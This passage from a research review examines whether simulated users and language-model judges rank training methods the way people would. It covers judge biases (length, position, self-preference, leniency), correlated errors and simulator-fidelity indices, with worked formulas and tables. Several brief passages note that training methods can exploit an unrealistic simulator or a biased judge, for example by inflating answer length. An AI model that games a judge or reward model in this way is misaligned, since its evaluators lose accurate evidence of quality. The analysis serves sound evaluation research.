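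In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combine real conversations with people's own reports of why they sent each message. They then train a user simulator to show 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments, including changing the requirements midway and failing to answer a request for clarification.

Prompted models make poor stand-ins for real users. For example, an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users. With simulators trained for the purpose, its completion rate was within about ten points of the rate with real users. This could distort a ranking, because a method that teaches an agent to handle unclear requests would show less benefit when simulated users are always clear.

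Phan and colleagues then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user and tested them with nine other simulators. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for the GPT-5.5-trained agent. Real people supplied the training conversations, but this testing used only simulators, so the result doesn't show which agent people would prefer.

### Ranking simulators is not ranking methods

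These experiments mostly rank simulators, by keeping the training method fixed and comparing the assistants that different simulators produce. They don't test ranking transfer, which depends on how a simulator orders methods. A simulator can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, feedback from AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators produced a poor PPO model, yet those annotators ranked PPO and three other methods in the same order as people did.

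The two questions are related, because a method can exploit an unrealistic user just as an assistant can. Suh and colleagues provide a small example. Besides training on whole simulated conversations, they trained an assistant to write single replies to real conversation histories, with no user simulator at all. Which approach is better depends on the simulator:

| Simulator used for whole-conversation training | WildBench win rate over single-reply training | Score difference with the second fine-tuned simulator |
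|---|---|---|
| Persona role-player | 42.1% | −4.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 50.7% | +1.9 |

A researcher who had only the persona role-player would probably decide that whole-conversation training wasn't worth the effort. With the fine-tuned simulator, whole-conversation training is about as good as single-reply training on WildBench and better in conversation. In tests with the persona role-player, the persona-trained assistant scored 0.3 points higher than the single-reply one, which would have led to a different conclusion. WildBench favours single-reply training because it tests one reply to a fixed conversation. People didn't judge the single-reply assistant, so it is unknown which of the two methods they would prefer.

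Phan and colleagues also used the same simulator to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that added coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts and next message. Coaching scored higher with all nine test simulators, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. This is some evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on how one particular simulator behaves. But all nine are language models and may behave in similar ways, and real users rarely write down the private thoughts that the coaching relies on.

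## Which errors do all simulated annotators share, so that randomizing leaves them in place?

When several simulated annotators agree on a ranking, they may be right or they may share a mistake, and pooling their judgments cannot average that mistake out.

### Three parts of an error

Let $h_m$ be the win rate of method $m$ with people. When annotator $k$ judges the method on run $t$, the simulated win rate is

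$$s_{mkt} = h_m + b_m + a_{mk} + e_{mkt}.$$

The shared bias $b_m$ is the average error over all the annotators that could be in the pool. The term $a_{mk}$ is annotator $k$'s departure from that average, and $e_{mkt}$ is noise that changes when the same annotator judges again. By definition the last two average zero. If $K$ independently drawn annotators each judge once, the expected squared error of their average is

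$$b_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K},$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two random parts. A larger pool shrinks both of those and leaves $b_m^2$ as it was.

In an invented example, people prefer method A to method B by two points, the annotators differ with a standard deviation of four points, and noise adds another six. The shared bias is zero for A and three points in favour of B. If the random errors for the two methods are independent, the results are:

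| Annotators | Typical error for B | Wrong order without shared bias | Wrong order with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points | 42% | 54% |
| 13 | 3.6 points | 24% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

A bias that all simulated annotators share affects the order of two methods only if it favors one method over the other. If that difference is large enough to reverse the order, adding more simulated annotators makes the wrong order almost certain.

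*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured the two random parts. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Running the same judge again changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100, because the changes went in both directions. In an earlier set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the score by four points, while replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved it by 0.2. These comparisons can't measure shared bias, because that requires human judgements of the same answers.

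### Why a pool of language models has less variety than it seems to

Suppose every annotator's error has variance $V$ and any two annotators' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $K$ errors then has variance $V\,(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$, the same as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. However large the pool, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about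 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model.

On a task closer to preference labelling, choosing the better of two answers, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. On the main dataset, the fact that some items are hard for everyone explained at most 13.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

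Correlated mistakes can put methods in the wrong order when the mistakes depend on a feature that one method's answers have more of, such as length. If nine judges all misjudge the same 50 prompts, but the mistakes favour each method equally often, most of their effect on the ranking cancels out over a long test.

Language models probably share errors because they learn from overlapping text and developers tune them toward similar ideas of a good answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which fits this explanation. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models, so choosing better judges may not make the pool more varied. Mixing developers helps only a little, since the average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them. The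 most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

Shared errors may also come from the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The study lists overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions and shared training as possible causes, but its data could not show which were responsible.

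Rewriting the prompt adds even less variety. When Kohli reworded the instructions, the panel's effective number of judges went from 2.18 to 2.17, and asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy ahead of other qualities, the overall score moved by half a point. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect, but mostly because it raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. In AlpacaFarm, too, the annotators clustered by underlying model rather than by prompt.

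Personas have similar limits. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had a small image model rate 50 photographs of city scenes under 24 personas, with 50 copies of each persona. Income and personality changed the ratings modestly, politics barely changed them, and gender had no effect. The personas also worsened a shared error, the overuse of extreme ratings. People used the two most extreme ratings 35% of the time, compared with about 65% for the model without a persona and 78% with one. Personas did not improve the model's agreement with people. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that personas changed most models' judgements of search results only slightly.

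### Length, formatting and length-controlled win rates

Model judges have often favoured long answers, which helps any training method that makes answers longer. In 2024 Dubois and other researchers introduced a correction for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm. They fitted a model of the judge's verdicts in which the chance that method $m$ beats the reference answer on prompt $x$ is

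$$P = \sigma\big(\theta_m + \phi_m\,\ell_x + \psi_m\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the method's general advantage, $\ell_x$ is a scaled measure of how much longer its answer is than the reference answer, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average of $P$ with $\ell_x$ set to zero. It estimates how often the method would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

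For example, suppose method A wins 60% of comparisons and method B, whose answers are as long as the reference answers, wins 56%. A's 60% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If length contributes 0.30 of that, A's length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.11)$, or about 53%, while B's stays at 56%, so B ranks above A.

Controlling for length made AlpacaEval agree better with people. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, compared several automatic rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. AlpacaEval 2.0's Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking was 0.815 without length control and 0.869 with it. Yorke notes that the official configuration of Arena-Hard v2.0 uses a similar correction, style control, which adjusts for formatting as well as length.

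However, length control adjusts the overall win rate and leaves each individual verdict unchanged, as Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. It therefore corrects only the final judging. If the same judge also labels the training pairs, the reward model still learns to score long answers higher, and a method that optimizes hard will still produce them.

It is unclear how strong length bias is in current judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026, and found a correlation below 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict. But a judge biased toward longer answers could still show no correlation if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) instead added harmless padding to answers.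 Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for a very small model and still about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

Formatting is harder to correct because it has so many forms. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) tested four older judges on Arena-Hard and found that they were generally quite sensitive to features such as formatting, though some much more than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that changing the benchmark's questions had little effect on the order of models, possibly because the judge responded partly to a style that each model uses whatever the question.

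### Position, a model's own family and leniency

Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or last. Norman and colleagues measured it as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%, and it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest position biases even though their verdicts were very repeatable. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured the first answer on the preference task despite an instruction not to, so pooling them would have kept the bias.

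Randomization works for position bias if the researcher randomizes the order of the answers and not only the judges. If a method wins with probability $p+c$ when its answer appears first and $p-c$ when it appears second, it wins with probability $p$ on average over random orders. The bias then acts as noise, as it did in PRISM-X. With a fixed order, the bias can change the ranking if some methods appear first more often than others, or if one method has more close comparisons, where position can determine the winner.

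*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested preferred answers from their own family. This bias is partly a difference between annotators, so a pool with several families should reduce it. A pool drawn from one developer, such as AlpacaFarm's, doesn't get this reduction. Much of the bias cancels out when every method starts from the same base model, but a method that fine-tunes on answers written by GPT-4 could still gain an unfair advantage with GPT judges.

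*Who Judges Matters* also links much of the preference to the probability the judge model assigns to the text. If different model families assign high probability to similar text, a method that moves answers toward that style might score higher with all of them, and mixing families wouldn't remove the advantage.

Leniency can reverse the ranking of two methods because scores have a maximum. Adding the same amount to every score would preserve the order, but answers near the maximum can't gain the full amount. Suppose half of method A's answers deserve 10 out of 10 and half deserve 6, while all of method B's deserve 7.8. A's average should be 8.0, ahead of B's 7.8. If a lenient judge adds two points to each score, up to the maximum of 10, A averages 9.0 and B averages 9.8.

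In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models an average of 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. The models' scores were so close that the leader changed in 5.4% of comparisons between two models' answers to a first-turn question when the judge ran again. Other judges' scores differed by about two points, so leniency isn't universal. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models graded work lower than humans did on its grading tasks and seemed reluctant to give top marks.

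### Methods of similar quality

Judges usually earn their reputation by ranking models that differ widely, but researchers mostly use them to compare models that differ little. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent work on preference optimization reports results only from AlpacaEval, and the typical improvement is about two points. They therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only the pairs of models that each automatic ranking placed close together:

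| Automatic ranking | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means 93% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.196 means about 60% are. Guessing would give 50%. A two-point gain on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. Length control also helped only over the whole range. For close pairs, the uncorrected scores did slightly better, but this difference may not mean much because each version had its own set of close pairs.

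*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when models had similar performance. It adds that the judge that most often picks the better answer isn't always the best at ranking models.

Only part of this failure comes from shared bias. Models with close scores are often close in people's votes too, so the human order may also be uncertain. Noise is also larger relative to a small gap. When Yorke ran one judge three times, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Ayyagari found that, depending on the judge, the models in two to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks have too few prompts.

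More prompts and reruns would reduce those problems but not a bias common to the judges. Ayyagari checked 15 orderings that he expected from developers' product tiers, public leaderboards and similar evidence. Gemini reproduced 12 of them on every run, but only eight held for every judge. All the judges contradicted two, and length may explain one of those. Since the expectations didn't come from a matched human test, the judges may have been right.

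Two versions of one model, trained by different methods, might be easier to compare than Xu and colleagues' results suggest, because they share a style and a family. But they might be harder to compare if they differ mainly in how much their training methods exploit the judge. The models in Chatbot Arena differ in too many ways to show which is true.

### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

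A judge can also have reasons that don't appear in its instructions. For Arena-Hard Auto, the automatic version of Arena-Hard, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They tried to predict the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five scores $f_{i1},\dots,f_{i5}$:

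$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

A version fitted with squares and products of the scores left, on average, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained. The figure was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52 to 61% for QwQ-32B. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without.

The judges' scores on most of the criteria were also correlated above 0.93, so an answer that scored well on one criterion tended to score well on nearly all of them. Conciseness scores were less correlated with the others, but they had little influence on the verdict.

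The unexplained part isn't necessarily noise. A judge might give more weight to correctness for a maths question and to style for a poem, which one set of weights can't capture. It might also respond to something outside the five criteria. Pooling judges will average out noise, but not an unlisted criterion that they share. Rerunning each judge would help separate the two, since only noise changes between runs.

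Feuer and colleagues found that the benchmark's final step, converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, hides the problem. The five criteria explained almost all of the variance that remained after the conversion, so the leaderboard looked orderly even though many of the verdicts behind it had no clear connection to the stated criteria.

### A predictor that worked only on synthetic answers

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' standard for an engaging answer matches what people vote for. They collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum Reddit. Votes depend heavily on how many people see a question, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels.

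For the main test they took 900 questions, with one real answer at each level. Models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) then wrote answers to the same questions, aiming at each of the four levels. The DeepSeek model also scored every answer, real or synthetic, on ten qualities, grouped under logic, emotion and expression. Finally, the researchers trained a program to predict an answer's level from those scores:

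| Trained on | Tested on | Spearman correlation | Top answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

With four answers per question, guessing identifies the top one 25% of the time, so what the program learned from synthetic answers was useless on real ones. When the models wrote answers meant to be more engaging, they made the reasoning more explicit, while real voters tended to favor emotion and memorable expression. All four families failed in the same way, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10. Other kinds of predictor trained on synthetic answers did no better, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the failure.

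The contrast between 0.947 and −0.073 overstates the problem, though. The synthetic answers were labeled with the levels the models had been told to aim for, rather than with votes, and those levels are easy to recover. Votes on real answers are hard to predict from text, and the same ten qualities reached a correlation of only 0.359 when the researchers used them to rank real answers directly.

Engagement also depends on more than quality. A joke posted early by a well-known author can collect more votes than a careful explanation, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat votes as a direct measure of preference. When 100 people compared 134 ordinary AI answers with real ones side by side, the majority preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of cases, though it found the AI answer less human-looking in 93.3%. Alignment researchers usually collect side-by-side choices like these, so the failure to predict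 votes may not carry over to their comparisons.

### Biases that people share

A simulator is wrong only where it differs from people, and people have biases too. In PRISM-X, people preferred longer answers about as strongly as GPT-4o did. People should then prefer a training method that makes answers longer, and an accurate simulator should rank that method first. In that case, the simulator's preference for length is not an error, and removing it would make the simulator less accurate.

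Suppose a method's longer answers raise its win rate by $h$ points with people and $s$ points with simulated annotators. Without correction, length causes an error of $s-h$. Perfect length control removes the whole effect, including the part that people share, and leaves an error of $-h$. When both preferences favour length, the correction helps only if

$$s > 2h.$$

If people add four points for length and the simulated pool adds seven, keeping the pool's length effect gives an error of three points, and removing it entirely gives an error of four. Reducing it to the human level would be better than either, but measuring the human effect, $h$, requires human labels.

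AlpacaEval agreed better with Chatbot Arena after length control, which suggests that its judge favored longer responses much more than the site's visitors did. But in PRISM-X, full length control would probably have moved the simulated ratings away from the human ones. The right correction for length therefore depends on the judge, the people and the task.

Some researchers may regard people's preference for longer answers as a flaw and want to rank methods without its influence. They can use length control, but they need to apply it to both the simulated and the human win rates, or the two rankings will measure different things.

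## How can one tell whether a simulator is good enough to rank methods?

The surest test of a simulator is to rank the same methods using human feedback and compare the two rankings, but doing this for every method would make the simulator unnecessary. Researchers therefore use cheaper checks. Some, such as measuring how often the simulator agrees with people on single judgements, give only weak evidence about rankings. Ranking a few chosen methods with human feedback tests the simulator's rankings more directly.

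### Agreement and variability

The most common check is how often a simulated annotator picks the same answer as a person. This agreement rate counts errors without regard to which method they favour. In AlpacaFarm, a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people as often as the pool of simulated annotators did, yet it reversed the order of PPO and best-of-1024. The rate can also understate how well a simulator ranks methods. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o predicted individuals' choices poorly but ordered the models almost correctly.

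Comparing how much annotators disagree is somewhat more informative, provided the researcher separates differences in taste from inconsistency. Suppose person $i$ prefers the first answer in a pair with probability $p_i$, and the average over people is $\bar p$. Two different people disagree with probability $D_{\text{between}} = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One person who judges the pair twice, with the first choice forgotten, gives two different answers with average probability $D_{\text{self}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. Subtracting gives

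$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{self}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p_i),$$

so the gap between the two rates measures how much tastes differ. Label noise can imitate inconsistency, but only a mixture of annotators can imitate differences in taste.

Dubois and colleagues measured the two together. Even a pool that matches both rates may still have a shared bias.

### Looking human and ranking correctly

Researchers often test a user simulator by checking whether its simulated users behave like people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning tasks such as trips and meals. The two groups differed on most of the ten dimensions measured. In three of the four kinds of task, for example, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people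 worked step by step. Comparisons like this show where a simulator is unrealistic, but not whether the differences would change a ranking of methods.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, tested that link with simulated users who click on search results. Four simulators each ranked ten search systems, and Zerhoudi compared the rankings with one from relevance judgements. A program also tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Its score is 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it always succeeds. The results on a collection of 1,257 real sessions were:

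| How the simulated user clicks | Detector's score | Kendall's tau with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| By position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| By position only | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| Down the list until satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| In the style of a language model | 0.804 | 0.956 |

How human a simulator looked to the detector was almost unrelated to how accurately it ranked the systems, with a correlation of 0.09 over two collections and six repetitions. The least human-like simulator ranked the systems best, while the one that ignored relevance looked more human than two of the others but ranked no better than chance. Comparing how far down the page simulated and real users clicked was a better guide to ranking accuracy, which had a correlation of −0.43 with the distance from real behaviour. However, the 48 results come from only four simulators, and the search systems were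 artificial mixtures of true relevance and random noise.

A simulator's realism can matter more for estimating how good methods are than for ranking them. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had a simulator rank twelve conversational search systems on test collections from three years. Its tau with the ranking from official assessors was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91, and removing the simulated user's persona did not eliminate the agreement. The ranking used only the simulator's judgements of search results, so unrealistic messages could not affect it, but they did affect estimates of quality. A prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people. On turns where people's queries found nothing relevant, its queries found something relevant 57% of the time. A fine-tuned simulator had no detectable bias of this kind.

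Averages can also hide bad conversations. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) count a simulated conversation as valid only if it conveys at least 80% of the user's task, passes basic quality checks, ends properly and passes as human on at least one of three detectors. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. When the task had seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13%. A simulator that works mainly on simple tasks could lead to the wrong ranking of methods whose advantage lies in complicated ones.

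### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest index of simulator fidelity. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a customer. It had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 language models play the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. A program checked whether the final database was correct, and each customer then rated the agent in a survey.

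The User-Sim Index (USI) averages six scores:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

The table gives the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and of people, whom the researchers scored by comparing separate groups of participants.

| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | Style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
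| $D_2$ | How much information users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| $D_3$ | Questions, doubt and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| $D_4$ | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| $100(1-\text{ECE})$ | How often the agent succeeds | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval | Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **USI** | | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Each of the first four parts averages several measures. If a behaviour has rate $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, its score is

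$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

ECE is the expected calibration error. The researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers:

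$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$. Eval is 100 minus the average error in the survey ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed a larger share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, because they were cooperative and volunteered information early. It completed a smaller share with four models built to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

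The researchers then tried to fix the problems by prompting GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

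Most of that fall came from $D_4$, which dropped by 23.5 points and lowered the index by 3.9 points. $D_4$ is very sensitive to rare behaviour. Emotional language fell from 1.3% of messages, the same rate as in people's messages, to 0.7%, and under the formula that change alone cuts the score for emotional language from 100 to 70. The rise in calibration error is harder to dismiss, although the test covered only one model and one prompt.

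### A high index and a correct ranking

Nobody has yet shown that the index predicts rankings of agents. People interacted with only one agent, so the study has no human ranking to compare with a simulated one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. The simulators kept their order, except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been only 0.3 points apart, swapped places. This suggests that the index ranks simulators consistently, but it doesn't test how well those simulators rank agents.

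The equal weights can also lead to odd choices of simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all the simulators, 0.081, the same as for people. Its index was only 60.3, 28th of 31, largely because it didn't talk like a customer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the highest calibration error, 0.339, but a better index of 62.1. A researcher comparing agents by success rate would probably do better with Claude, although a simulator with a low calibration error for one agent won't necessarily rank several correctly.

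The definition of success matters too. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program's verdicts could therefore rank two agents differently than the participants' verdicts would.

### Known effects and matching failures

A simulator should at least reproduce effects already seen with people. A missing effect is a warning. For example, AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the overoptimization seen with human feedback. Reproducing an effect is weaker evidence if researchers chose the simulator's settings to produce it, as they did with AlpacaFarm's noisy pool.

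*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a more specific test for simulated users of coding agents. Some recorded sessions show a user objecting to something the agent did, such as a change that was later undone. If the agent in a new run avoids that action, the simulated user should not raise the objection. Simply comparing the new run with the recording cannot test this, because the recording doesn't show how the user would have answered a different agent.

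Checking whether a simulator reproduces the real pattern of failures is an even more direct test of whether it can rank methods, because methods often differ in which problems they fix. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that, of three robot simulators, the one where disturbances harmed policies in the way closest to reality also ranked the policies best.

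Agents appear to fail for different reasons with simulated customers than with real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete τ-bench shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures and the user for 40.0% when the users were simulated, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% when they were people. A method that helps an agent recover from customers' mistakes would therefore probably look less useful in simulation than it is with real customers.

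They also found that changing the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on the tasks that looked hardest in simulation, which it had failed all five times, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the gap between simulated and real results is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row 17% of the time, so selecting tasks by their simulated results exaggerates the gap. When the researchers changed the simulated user's prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by basing difficulty on the average across all their simulators.

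The simulator also matched some people better than others. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Telling it to be less polite lowered the error for the second group by 4.9 points but raised it for the first by 2.4. Anyone who claims that a simulator is accurate therefore has to say for which people. The study tested only one agent, GPT-4o, so it doesn't rank agents either.

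Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused human conversations from the τ-bench study to score simulators on outcomes as well as resemblance. For outcomes, they checked whether the agent succeeded in the same cases with simulated and real users, and whether its failures had the same causes. The simulators ranked differently on outcomes than on resemblance. Kantharuban and Mueller also warn about using the same measure to build a simulator and to evaluate it. For example, the evolved personas of Chopra and colleagues led by a wide margin on a naturalness score built from the same conversation features that had guided their construction.

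### Planting faults to test the checks

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested checks used to evaluate simulators. Simulated users replayed real work sessions, and the researchers introduced ten faults into their behaviour, such as stopping early, changing the goal or approving broken work. Three published sets of checks caught six, five and six of the faults, and the behavioural index from the τ-bench study caught none. All four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent, which is the fault that most directly distorts a ranking.

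Some faults even raised the scores. The original simulator's conversations were longer than people's, so cutting them short made their length more realistic. One set of checks also gave higher scores to simulated users who approved broken work in almost every comparison.

The researchers' own set caught all ten faults, though they had designed it with such faults in mind. It includes a comparison of agent rankings, which did detect the favouritism. They used the set to score six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a tau of 0.67, or six of 36 pairs in the wrong order. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like a human overall but had a tau of 0.44, or ten pairs in the wrong order. MIMESIS, which had done well as a training partner for agents, had the lowest ranking score.

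The published scores give a Spearman correlation of about zero between ranking accuracy and realistic group behaviour, and 0.49 between ranking accuracy and faithfulness to each user's goals, limits and manner. Six simulators are too few for either figure to be reliable. The reference ranking is also imperfect, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred real users' satisfaction from their messages. It did the same for simulated users, and if it misread both groups in the same way, the agreement between the rankings would look too high.

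### How many prompts and how many methods?

Human rankings also have errors. AlpacaFarm used 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. In the larger of the two reversals, the methods' human win rates differed by 3.6 points. That is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

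$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts per method. For three points and win rates near 50%, that is roughly 4,400, more than five times as many as AlpacaFarm used.

Comparing two methods directly is cheaper than comparing each with a common reference. If their win rates against the reference are 51.5% and 48.5%, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the first beats the second 53% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 judgements in total instead of 8,700, which is about $650 instead of $2,600 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid. The saving depends on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right, and a direct comparison doesn't measure either method's win rate against the reference.

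Evaluating on more prompts does not remove the random variation between training runs. If a method's win rate has a standard deviation of one point across runs, the difference between two methods trained once each has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. A three-point gap is then only about two standard errors, however many people judge the outputs.

Correlations over a handful of methods are even less precise. AlpacaFarm's Spearman correlation of 0.94 over six methods has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.99, using a standard approximation. If the observed correlation were 0.9, raising the lower end of the interval to 0.7 would take about 14 methods. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a tau of 0.66 over twelve systems, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.90. When they kept only the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 in the same year's collection and 0.87 in the next year's.

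A repeat of the human evaluation might not reproduce the original ranking. If the human win rates of AlpacaFarm's six methods were exactly right, a new sample of 805 prompts would put all six in the same order only about half the time. Splitting the human judgements in half and comparing the rankings from each half shows how much agreement a perfect simulator could reach.

### A procedure for validating a simulator

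Together, these checks form a procedure that costs much less than testing every method with people. Researchers have tried parts of it, but no published study appears to have carried out all of it.

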